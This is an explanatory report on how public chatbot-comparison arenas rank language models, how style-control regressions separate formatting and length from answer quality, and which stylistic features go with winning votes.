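# Formatting and style preferences in crowdsourced chatbot comparisons and their effect on trained models

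## How do public chatbot comparisons work, and how do they reach training?

Chatbot arenas are public websites where people ask two anonymous AI systems the same question, read the answers side by side and vote for the one they prefer. The systems are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The sites use the votes to rank the models, and developers cite these rankings widely. The sites also release some of the votes as data.

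Answers that are long and heavily formatted tend to do well in these votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted one such ranking for style in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and several well-known models changed places. Style here means measurable features of presentation: length, headers, lists, bold text, emoji and tone. Models produce most of this formatting with Markdown, plain-text marks such as asterisks and hash signs that a chat window displays as bold type, lists and headers. Whether style also contributes to quality is an open question. But developers use votes like these to train and select their models, so the style voters prefer could become more common in chatbots' answers.

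### One battle

The largest arena is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. The research group LMSYS originally ran it. The company that grew out of the project renamed it LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

Suppose a visitor asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The site picks two models and sends both the question. One replies in three plain sentences. The other opens with a header, gives seven numbered steps and puts its warning about hot water in bold. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The exchange from prompt to vote is called a battle, and the site shows the models' names only after the vote.

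Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask people to compare two answers because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard, but anyone can say which answer they like better. They set no questions of their own, so the prompts are whatever people choose to ask, and they filter out conversations that mention a model's or company's name. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after people learn the names do not count towards the ranking.

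A vote records the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for the choice. If our visitor preferred the answer with seven steps, nobody can tell from the vote whether that was because the steps were more accurate, more complete or just easier to follow.

The procedure has changed a little over the years. LMArena (2025) describes a version in which users can continue a conversation after voting. If they do, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, though one session had 118 votes. More recently, the company began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that votes from these battles have counted since 12 May 2026. The site discards skipped votes, so each remaining vote is a choice between the left and right answers.

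### From votes to ratings

No visitor compares all the models, so the arena has to infer a ranking from a great many separate pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each chatbot one strength score, b. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(b_A − b_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_A − b_B))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Each battle is one row in the regression, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A common way to handle a draw is to count it as half a win for each model. In the rating systems that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines, a draw transfers points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one.

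Chatbot Arena used to report Elo scores, which come from a chess rating system that updates both players' ratings after every game. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley-Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation. The published ratings still use a chess-style scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of b equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points.

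If a model wins 60% of its decisive battles against another, its odds of winning are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and multiplying that by 174 gives a rating gap of about 70 points. A rating is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings. To keep the scale steady over time, LMArena fixed the rating of one old model, Mixtral-8x7b-instruct, at 1,114 and rated the others relative to it.

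A single number per model predicts win rates fairly well but not exactly, judging by a rough check against early results published by Chiang and colleagues. GPT-4-turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of battles, and that older GPT-4 beat the small model Mistral-7b-instruct in 80%. If strengths add up as the formula requires, GPT-4-turbo should beat Mistral-7b-instruct about 89% of the time, and it did so 90% of the time. The same calculation predicts that GPT-4-turbo should beat Llama-2-13b-chat 85% of the time, but it won 79% of their 157 battles.

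Scores at the top of the table are so close that even a weak preference for style could change a model's rank. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published for 22 November, the first model had 1,527 points and the second had 1,520, which corresponds to a 51% chance that the first would beat the second. The fifteenth had 1,493. If a change in presentation alone raised the fifteenth model's win rate against an equally rated opponent from 50% to 52%, it would gain about 14 points, enough to draw level with the fifth.

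The regression can also include factors other than the models' strength. In battles taken from ordinary chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage when the earlier part of the conversation came from a model made by the same company. Arena added a term for each effect to the regression to keep it out of the scores. Adjusting a ranking for style uses the same method.

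### The arenas and their public data

Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, reported that Chatbot Arena had more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by mid-2026. The text leaderboard accounts for 9.2 million of those votes, across 427 models. Only a small part of this data is public.

The first release, in July 2023, had 33,000 conversations and their votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for its Llama 2 models, which outsiders could not get. The next release, usually called the 55K release, came in May 2024 and has more than 55,000 battles covering over 70 models. LMSYS (2024) issued it for a contest with $100,000 in prizes, in which entrants predicted how people voted in 25,000 hidden battles. The 140K release of July 2025 has about 140,000 conversations from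 17 April to 25 July of that year. Each row gives the full conversation and one of the four outcomes. It also gives counts of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and Markdown elements, which make the data convenient for studying style. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 53 models in the release and a licence that permits reuse with attribution.

The French government has run its own arena, Compar:IA, since October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, with about 89% of the material in French. Battles work much as they do on Chatbot Arena, except that users can also react to single messages, and they see an estimate of the energy each answer used when the models' names are revealed. Users don't need an account and aren't paid. Schools and universities use the site often, so its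 voters probably differ from Chatbot Arena's. Only part of the data has been published. By June 2026, the Ministère de la Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* listed 410,000 conversations, 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions.

### How preferences train a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which makes it fluent but not a good assistant. They use preference data in later stages of training, which shape how the model answers. These data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled to show which answer somebody preferred. A battle with a clear winner already has this format.

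Developers can use the data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. Training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones, typically using the Bradley-Terry formula again: P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B). Here r is specific to one answer, whereas the leaderboard score b is the same for every answer a chatbot writes. If bulleted lists often went with winning votes in the training data, a bulleted list may therefore raise an answer's reward score.

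In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score then guides the training of the policy, the model people will talk to. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. This is called on-policy training because the current policy writes the answers it is trained on, so the training data changes with each update.

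Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs. It increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. In its basic form, the pairs stay fixed throughout training, and the answers may come from other models.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model compare answers instead. This LLM judge works from instructions and needs no votes, so its choices aren't guaranteed to match the public's. Arena tested recent models (GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models) as judges against a reward model it had trained on millions of its own votes. The reward model predicted human choices 8–10% more accurately.

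### Four routes from votes to a trained model

Votes can reach a trained model by at least four routes. Each could pass on voters' style preferences, but the kind of evidence differs from route to route.

1. Training on released votes. A developer takes a public dataset and uses the pairs for DPO or to fit a reward model. LMSYS offered the 55K release partly as a testbed for reward models, and Termignon and colleagues name both RLHF and DPO as uses for theirs. When they surveyed people who had asked for access to the Compar:IA data, 32% of the 25 who replied used it mostly to train models. There are limits on this: answers written by proprietary models in that dataset are for analysis and evaluation only. Because the data are public, anyone can repeat the training and look at what happens to style, so this route is open to experiment. How far large companies rely on it is another matter,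 since they mostly do not publish what they train on.

2. Fine-tuning on arena prompts. Here the developer keeps the questions and may throw the votes away, training the model further on answers from some other source. A prompt contains no verdict on formatting. The taste would have to enter with the answers, for instance if the developer picked ones likely to win a battle. The supply of prompts is well documented: under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that tests an unreleased model receives conversation data to help improve it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that developers' access to such data has been very unequal, though Arena disputes parts of their paper. What companies do with the conversations is much harder to find out.

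3. Training against a stand-in for the voters. A reward model that has learned to predict votes, or an LLM judge that agrees with them, can score new answers without end, and the policy trains on those scores. Arena's own reward model shows how close the imitation can get. For models released after its training data ended, the ranking it produced correlated with the ranking from live votes at more than 0.98. Arena uses it to rank models, in a service called AutoEval that Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to 30 July, and its account says nothing of training a policy on the scores. Researchers can test the general mechanism on open models. They cannot see which reward models sit inside commercial training runs.

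4. Choosing among candidates by arena score. A developer makes several versions of a model, enters them under codenames and releases one that voters liked. Arena's policy allows this explicitly. A variant collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it first, and the developer gets the result in private. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site as "summit" before its release, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and Arena suggests AutoEval for cutting a large pool of candidates down to a shortlist. No vote ever enters the training data on this route. Still, if the candidates differ in how much they format and voters like formatting, the version that ships will tend to be one of the more formatted ones. The testing is on public record, but companies seldom describe the versions they dropped, and without those the part that style played in the choice is a matter of inference.

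## How does style control separate style from the rest of an answer?

Style control adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry regression, which can then attribute part of a model's success to how its answers look. The regression uses existing votes on unedited answers to estimate how often each model would win if the two answers in every battle were equal in length and formatting.

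Li and colleagues introduced style control in August 2024 to help explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested. They asked readers to imagine one model that gives correct but terse answers and another that makes more mistakes but writes long, well-formatted ones. If both end up with the same rating, the rating alone doesn't show which model is more accurate.

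### Turning two answers into four numbers

The 2024 version uses four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature f, the two answers in a battle give a single number:

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing the difference between two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give −20 / 1,020, or about −0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens give −20 / 60, or about −0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but few readers would notice that in the first pair, whereas in the second pair one answer is twice as long. Answers of 500 and 1,000 tokens also give about −0.33, because only the proportion matters.

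For Markdown counts, comparing twelve headers with none gives a ratio of 1, the same as comparing one header with none. So when one answer is plain, the feature records that the other has some formatting but not how much.

If neither answer has any headers, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set it to 0 in *RSI Arena*. They had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, asked people to compare the chatbots, and fitted the ratings the way Chatbot Arena does. They add up each feature over all the turns of a conversation, and they remove code blocks before counting Markdown because a program comment that begins with a hash sign could otherwise be counted as a header.

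The last step is to standardise each feature, so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. This makes the coefficients for length and headers comparable. Li and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.249. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56% of the time instead of 50%. If the standard deviation of the ratio were 0.3, that answer would have nearly twice as many tokens as the other answer.

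### Estimating strength and style together

The regression then becomes:

P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(X·b + Z·g)

X·b is the difference between the two models' scores, b_A − b_B. Z holds the four style differences for the battle, and g holds their coefficients. The procedure fits b and g together, but the adjusted ranking uses only b.

A model that writes long answers tends to do so in every battle, but how much longer they are than its opponent's varies from prompt to prompt. Style control depends on this variation. Since every model has its own score in the regression, the estimate of g comes from battles in which the style difference departs from what those two models usually show. If each model kept to a fixed length relative to the others, any split of a long-winded model's wins between length and strength would fit the votes equally well.

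Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of decisive battles. In half of these battles, A's answer is 0.5 standard deviations longer than B's, and A wins 54%. In the other half, it is 2.5 standard deviations longer, and A wins 66%. In log-odds, the unit the regression uses, these win rates are 0.16 and 0.66. Two extra standard deviations of length therefore go with a rise of 0.50, or about 0.25 each. At that rate, A would win about 51% of battles if the answers were equally long.

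The formula gives the same result more directly. A 60% win rate is 0.405 in log-odds. The length term accounts for 1.5 × 0.249 = 0.374 of that, which leaves about 0.03, or a win rate of 51%. On the leaderboard's scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to about 5.

The 51% in this example is an extrapolation, because none of the invented battles had answers of equal length. A real arena has plenty of battles overall between answers of similar length, but when two models have very different habits, the adjusted gap between them relies on a straight line fitted to other models' battles. Chatbot Arena estimates one length coefficient for the whole site, so the battles between A and B have hardly any influence on how much the adjustment reduces A's lead.

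In the first round of the *RSI Arena* experiment, the chatbot trained by the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens, and adjusting for style raised its rating from 796 to 887. NVIDIA had made the base model and trained its own assistant from it. The adjustment lowered that assistant's rating from 1,182 to 1,094, erasing its lead over the best of the agents' chatbots, which fell from 1,161 to 1,095. However, Huang and colleagues had only 795 votes for these ratings, and the 95% interval around NVIDIA's adjusted rating runs from 990 to 1,200. An arena of that size can show that style affects the ranking, but it has too few votes to settle the order.

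### What happened to the 2024 ranking

When Li and colleagues applied style control to Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest remained first and two experimental versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro remained second. The ranking changed considerably below them. Five models that had shared sixth place in the raw ranking came fourth, sixth, ninth, eleventh and eighteenth in the adjusted one.

LMSYS's original post, *Does style matter?*, also reports an ablation, which repeats the analysis with some parts left out. One version of the regression controls only for length, and another only for the three Markdown features. The table gives the ranks of some models that changed rank and two that hardly moved.

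| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

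Style explained at least part of both puzzles. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell five places, mostly from controlling for the Markdown features, and Claude 3 Opus rose six. Grok-2-mini, xAI's small model, fell twelve places, and controlling for either set of features alone lowered it nine.

The size of these moves warrants some caution, because a five-way tie suggests that the models in this part of the table had similar scores.

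The ablation also can't divide a model's change in rank into a part due to length and a part due to formatting, because the features overlap. Claude 3 Opus rose to 8th when the regression contained only Markdown, but to 10th when it contained length as well. This is likely because long answers tend to have more lists. Without a length term, the list count partly stands in for length and has a coefficient of 0.111, which falls to 0.031 when length is included. A model that uses few lists, as Claude 3 Opus apparently did, gets more credit from the larger coefficient.

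On hard prompts, a subset of more demanding questions, the changes were similar. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with chatgpt-4o-latest for first. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th in all three versions of the regression, which controlled for different features.

### The same idea with another formula

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which Li and colleagues cite, was a forerunner of style control. It used a regression to correct an automatic benchmark, AlpacaEval, for answer length. AlpacaEval has a fixed set of 805 instructions. For each one, an LLM judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with that of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The tested model's score is its win rate against the baseline.

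The corrected version fits this equation:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + φ · tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the length coefficient. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the instructions.

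The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1, so beyond a certain point more length makes practically no difference. An answer one standard deviation longer gets a value of 0.76, two standard deviations give 0.96, and three give 0.995. Chatbot Arena's ratio also levels off, but unlike tanh it measures the difference relative to the lengths of the two answers. With a standard deviation of 200 tokens, AlpacaEval's formula would give about −0.10 both for 500 tokens against 520 and for 20 against 40. This is probably less of a drawback on a benchmark with fixed instructions and a single baseline than on a site where visitors may want anything from a single word to an essay.

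AlpacaEval fits each model separately, with its own length coefficient, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change existing scores. Chatbot Arena uses the same style coefficients for all models, so new votes can shift those coefficients and change every model's adjusted rating.

A separate coefficient for each model makes cheating possible. A developer could make a model give short answers to questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute its losses to length, and the correction would restore the lost wins. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on large length coefficients, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first. A shared coefficient makes this kind of cheating harder because no single model's battles can change it much.

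Dubois and colleagues also changed the length of models' answers on purpose, which is impossible with votes that have already been collected. They told the same models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with the standard prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. For Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, the range narrowed from 13.7–24.6% to 23.0–23.7%. Across all six models, the normalised spread between the prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

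The correction worked better for some models than for others. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. The experiment varied length by changing the instructions, which may also have changed the content. Some of the remaining difference may therefore be deserved, since a model told to be brief can leave out things the question needed.

Dubois and colleagues also compared the benchmark with human votes. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They used a Chatbot Arena ranking from before style control existed, so it still reflected any preference voters had for longer answers. If correcting for length brings the benchmark closer to that ranking, the judge had probably favored long answers more than the voters did. The models that dropped the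 most places were open ones trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's length bias.

### From an option to the default ranking

At first, style control was an extra view next to the ordinary leaderboard, and Li and colleagues planned to extend it to every category of prompt. LMArena then observed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. In 2025, its post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and a five-step scale of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the list of features. Arena announced in its own copy of the post that it planned to extend this version to all categories too.

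The adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena's records fit that date but don't quite confirm it. When LMArena relaunched its site that month, it listed style control as a feature but did not mention a new default, and its leaderboard changelog begins only in July. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced in the changelog that the leaderboard for models with web search would go back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. This exception makes sense only if the adjusted ranking was already the default elsewhere.

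Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Outsiders can also fit the rankings themselves using Arena-Rank, an open-source package of LMArena's ranking code that includes the style-controlled leaderboard as one of its examples. Arena says it uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because features like style control are easy to add.

The October 2026 replication by Huang and colleagues is the best guide to what the current version controls for. They followed Arena's style control and used length, headers, list items and bold text, the same four kinds of feature as in 2024. They did not include emoji or sentiment, which suggests that these never became part of the default adjustment. If so, a model that wins votes with a cheerful tone still benefits from that tone in its adjusted rating. The newer terms for screen position and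 a shared maker are unrelated to style.

Other leaderboards control for different factors. The data company Scale AI also ranks chatbots by user votes, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a Bradley-Terry model that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Loading time is part of a user's experience but not a property of the text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a confounder, an outside influence to remove from the score, is partly a matter of interpretation.

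### What the formula assumes

An adjusted rating holds style equal only in a statistical sense, and only for the features the regression measures. One difficulty is that the votes are observational. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning problem, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. If voters reward the correct result, the length coefficient includes some of that effect, and the adjustment then subtracts it from models that write long answers. It is therefore unclear from the regression whether the adjustment removes a bias or some of the answers' quality. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown to get around this.

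The formula also assumes that the effects are additive. A given surplus of lists adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the answer is longer or shorter than its rival, and however many headers it has. The effect of a feature also can't change direction. If the coefficient for length is positive, the predicted benefit keeps growing as the answer gets longer, though voters might well like some extra length and get annoyed by a lot of it. The ratio slows this growth, since it is 0.33 for an answer twice as long as its rival, 0.60 for one four times as long, and 0.78 for one eight times as long.

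Style control also uses a single set of coefficients for all prompts and all voters. Arena's decision about the search leaderboard is evidence that the effect of style depends on what people are doing. The effect probably also varies within the text arena, which takes in programming questions, poems and medical worries. Some voters presumably like bullet points, while others can't stand them. The coefficient is an average over all of these people and prompts, and it may describe few of them well.

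Finally, the features count formatting elements without measuring whether they suit the question. A list helps someone who is trying to get wine out of a carpet, but it would put most people off in a letter of condolence. Suppose one model uses lists only where they help, and another uses them everywhere. The first gains more votes from its lists than the average coefficient predicts, and the surplus stays in its adjusted rating. The second loses votes whenever its lists are unwelcome, but the adjustment still lowers its rating as though voters had liked them.

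## Which features of style go with winning votes?

The style coefficients used to adjust a ranking also estimate what voters tend to pick. In Chatbot Arena's regressions, length has by far the largest coefficient. On the French arena Compar:IA, bold text has the largest coefficient of the formatting features, and it still exceeds that of length in the fullest regression. These are correlations in votes on unedited answers, so they don't show whether a losing answer would have won with more bold text.

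### Length on Chatbot Arena

In 2024, LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249. This means that an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 is about 1.28), which gives it a 56% win rate against an equal opponent, or an advantage of about 43 rating points. For comparison, 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth on the text leaderboard of November 2026.

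The table shows the 2024 coefficients next to those that LMArena estimated in April 2025, when it added emoji and tone to the regression.

| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, without length | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.004 |

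When the regression includes length, the Markdown coefficients are small. If two answers were the same length but one was a standard deviation higher than the other in its use of each of lists, headers and bold, it would win about 52% of the time.

Leaving length out of the regression roughly triples the coefficients for lists and bold text, since both then partly stand in for length. When LMSYS left out the Markdown features instead, the length coefficient rose only from 0.249 to 0.267.

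LMSYS and LMArena did not report the number of battles behind these coefficients or their margins of error, so the order of the three Markdown features means little. Lists ranked first in 2024 and headers in 2025, and the gaps between the features amount to one or two rating points.

Length matters more, on average, when the chatbots can search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes from a search tab on Chatbot Arena, where 13 models competed in the spring of 2025. Using Chatbot Arena's method of normalised differences, they estimated a length coefficient of 0.334, or 40% higher odds of winning per standard deviation. When users asked only for a fact, the coefficient was 0.156, or 17% higher odds, presumably because they had little use for a longer answer.

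The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. In a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim next to them and 0.273 for citations that were irrelevant to it. Voters seem to have liked seeing sources whether or not they backed up the text.

### Other ways of measuring the same preference

Formatting looks more important in two studies of Chatbot Arena votes that used other methods. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues identified features automatically instead of choosing them beforehand. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features, and had a language model describe each feature. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

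Markdown formatting, with headings, lists and bold text taken together, raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points when length was held constant. The strongest preference reported for Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered the win rate by 31 points.

Their regression controls for length but not for which model wrote the answer. If the better models in the data also formatted more, some of the 19 points are due to those models' other strengths. The regression also combines the Markdown elements into one feature, while LMSYS's regression splits their shared association with votes across three.

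Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 English-language battles from June to August 2024 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which answer showed more of each of 40 traits. They then compared these judgements with the votes. Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Agreement is how often the vote went to the answer with more of the trait. Relevance is the share of battles in which Gemini found a difference in the trait. More structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16. Bold and italic text had a strength of 0.08, and conciseness had −0.09.

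According to Gemini's labels, the two answers differed in structure in 71% of the battles, and the more structured answer won about 62% of those. They differed in verbosity in 96%, and the more verbose answer won about 58% of those. Findeis and colleagues scored each trait separately and did not control for the models' strength, so when a good model wins with a long, structured answer, the win counts in favour of both traits.

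The same measure was applied to two datasets collected outside the arenas. Verbosity had a strength of 0.34 in MultiPref, which has votes from both expert and non-expert annotators, and 0.26 in PRISM, which has conversations about values and controversial subjects. So people who visit arenas are not the only ones who prefer longer answers. Bold and italics had a strength of 0.17 in MultiPref but only 0.01 in PRISM. The PRISM figure is little evidence about this preference, because the two answers differed in their use of bold and italics in just 2% of pairs.

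### Tone and emoji

For its 2025 study, LMArena had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation on the five-step scale. LMArena instructed it to ignore the user's messages and how gloomy or cheerful the subject was. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic and highly encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

The coefficients were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. Each was less than a fifth the size of the length coefficient. The emoji coefficient of −0.004 amounted to less than one rating point, and its sign may well be due to chance.

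LMArena also published the win rates for each pair of tones, and the differences there look much larger. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%, while positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. LMArena's explanation is that people sometimes ask a chatbot to "roast" them, and then prefer the one that does it properly.

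The win rates are larger partly because they don't control for other differences between answers. If the newer, more expressive models also give better answers, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't care about tone. Length and formatting also contribute. When LMArena removed them from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, which suggests that enthusiastic answers also tended to be longer or more formatted.

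The tone labels are less reliable than counts of words or asterisks. Findeis and colleagues tested this kind of labelling by using two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge the same pairs of answers. With either judge, GPT-5.1-Chat was found to use much less bold and italic text than GPT-4o. But the strength of the finding that its language was more casual was 0.03 with Gemini as the judge and 0.63 with Claude.

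Positivity is also only one part of tone, and a five-step scale from negative to positive would miss most of the traits that *VibeCheck* (2024) linked to winning votes. This automated analysis of battles involving Meta's Llama 3 70B found that winning responses tended to have more humour, less commentary on ethics, and more Markdown and emphasis. Llama showed all these traits more strongly than the GPT and Claude models it faced.

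### Bold text and varied vocabulary on Compar:IA

The most detailed estimates come from France. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 decisive votes on French-language battles between 116 models. Some conversations continued after the vote, so they reconstructed the text each voter had seen when voting. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression with style terms. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

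The table shows how much the odds of winning change with a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature. All estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
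| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimate for bold, 19% higher odds of winning, means a win rate of about 54% against an equal opponent, or 30 rating points. Its 95% interval is 16.0% to 22.4%. The last column uses 127,092 battles because some answers lacked one of the language measures. With formatting features alone, the estimate for bold on this smaller set was 20.4%, so dropping those battles doesn't explain why it shrinks.

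The estimate for each formatting feature falls when the regression includes the other four features, by about 60% for headers and lists. Answers with many headers usually also have a lot of bold text and lists, so an estimate for one feature alone partly reflects the others. The weakest result is for lists, whose estimate is too small to distinguish from zero once length and language are included.

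Vocabulary variety, which Chatbot Arena's style control doesn't include, has the largest positive estimate. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by sliding a 50-word window along the answer and dividing the number of different words in each window by 50, so a window with 40 different words scores 0.8. The simpler method, dividing the number of different words in the whole answer by its total words, gives long answers low scores because common words recur. The windowed measure is almost unrelated to length.

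The result held up with another measure of variety (+12.7%), without function words such as articles and prepositions (+11.7%), and without capitalised words, which was a rough way of removing names (+13.3%). It is less clear what voters are responding to. An answer might score well because it is better written, or because it uses more of the specific terms the subject calls for.

Readability formulas and average sentence length added little. A larger share of long sentences went with slightly lower odds, at −3.6%.

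Users chose the two models themselves in 19% of the battles, and they may have picked models they already had opinions about, which could bias the results. Restricting the full regression to randomly paired models left the estimates for bold at 12.4% and vocabulary variety at 16.0%. The estimate for length fell from 8.3% to 5.0%, and the one for headers from 6.8% to 5.1%, so those two are less dependable.

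Controlling for the models makes a much bigger difference. Without a strength score for each model, the full regression would have put bold at 29.1% instead of 11.0%, and vocabulary variety at 32.3% instead of 16.8%. Models that win often on Compar:IA tend to use more bold text. This pattern could easily account for a good part of the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown.

Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether formatting features work differently in combination, for example whether bold text helps more in an answer that already has headers. They tested all ten pairs of features, and no interaction remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This somewhat supports style control's assumption that the effects add up, although rare and overlapping features make interactions hard to detect.

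Effects of this size can reorder a ranking. Controlling for the five formatting features alone moved Mistral's mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th.

### Different topics and tasks

Bold text was associated with winning in all 14 subjects for which Compar:IA had at least 2,500 battles. The estimates range from +15.0% for education to +63.7% for politics and government, with business at +16.9%, health at +36.0% and law at +43.9%. The smaller subjects have wide intervals, three of which include zero, so the order of the subjects is uncertain and the consistent direction is better evidence than any single estimate.

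The kind of task makes more difference than the subject. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening prompts by task, using keywords such as the French words for "translate" or "summarise". They had not validated this method on the data, and about a third of the prompts fitted no category. The table lists the tasks by their estimate for bold text, and asterisks mark estimates whose 95% intervals exclude zero.

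| Task | Bold | Code blocks | Emoji | Headers | Lists | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | +38.9%* | −1.5% | −0.2% | −0.7% | −1.6% | 2,618 |
| Summary | +34.7%* | −4.5% | +5.7% | +10.2% | +2.0% | 2,943 |
| Code | +28.1%* | +13.1%* | +0.6% | +6.3% | +2.5% | 9,749 |
| Explanation | +26.7%* | −1.0% | +0.9% | +7.3%* | +14.4%* | 44,870 |
| Ideas | +19.1%* | +6.4% | −2.1% | +13.3%* | +3.2% | 4,408 |
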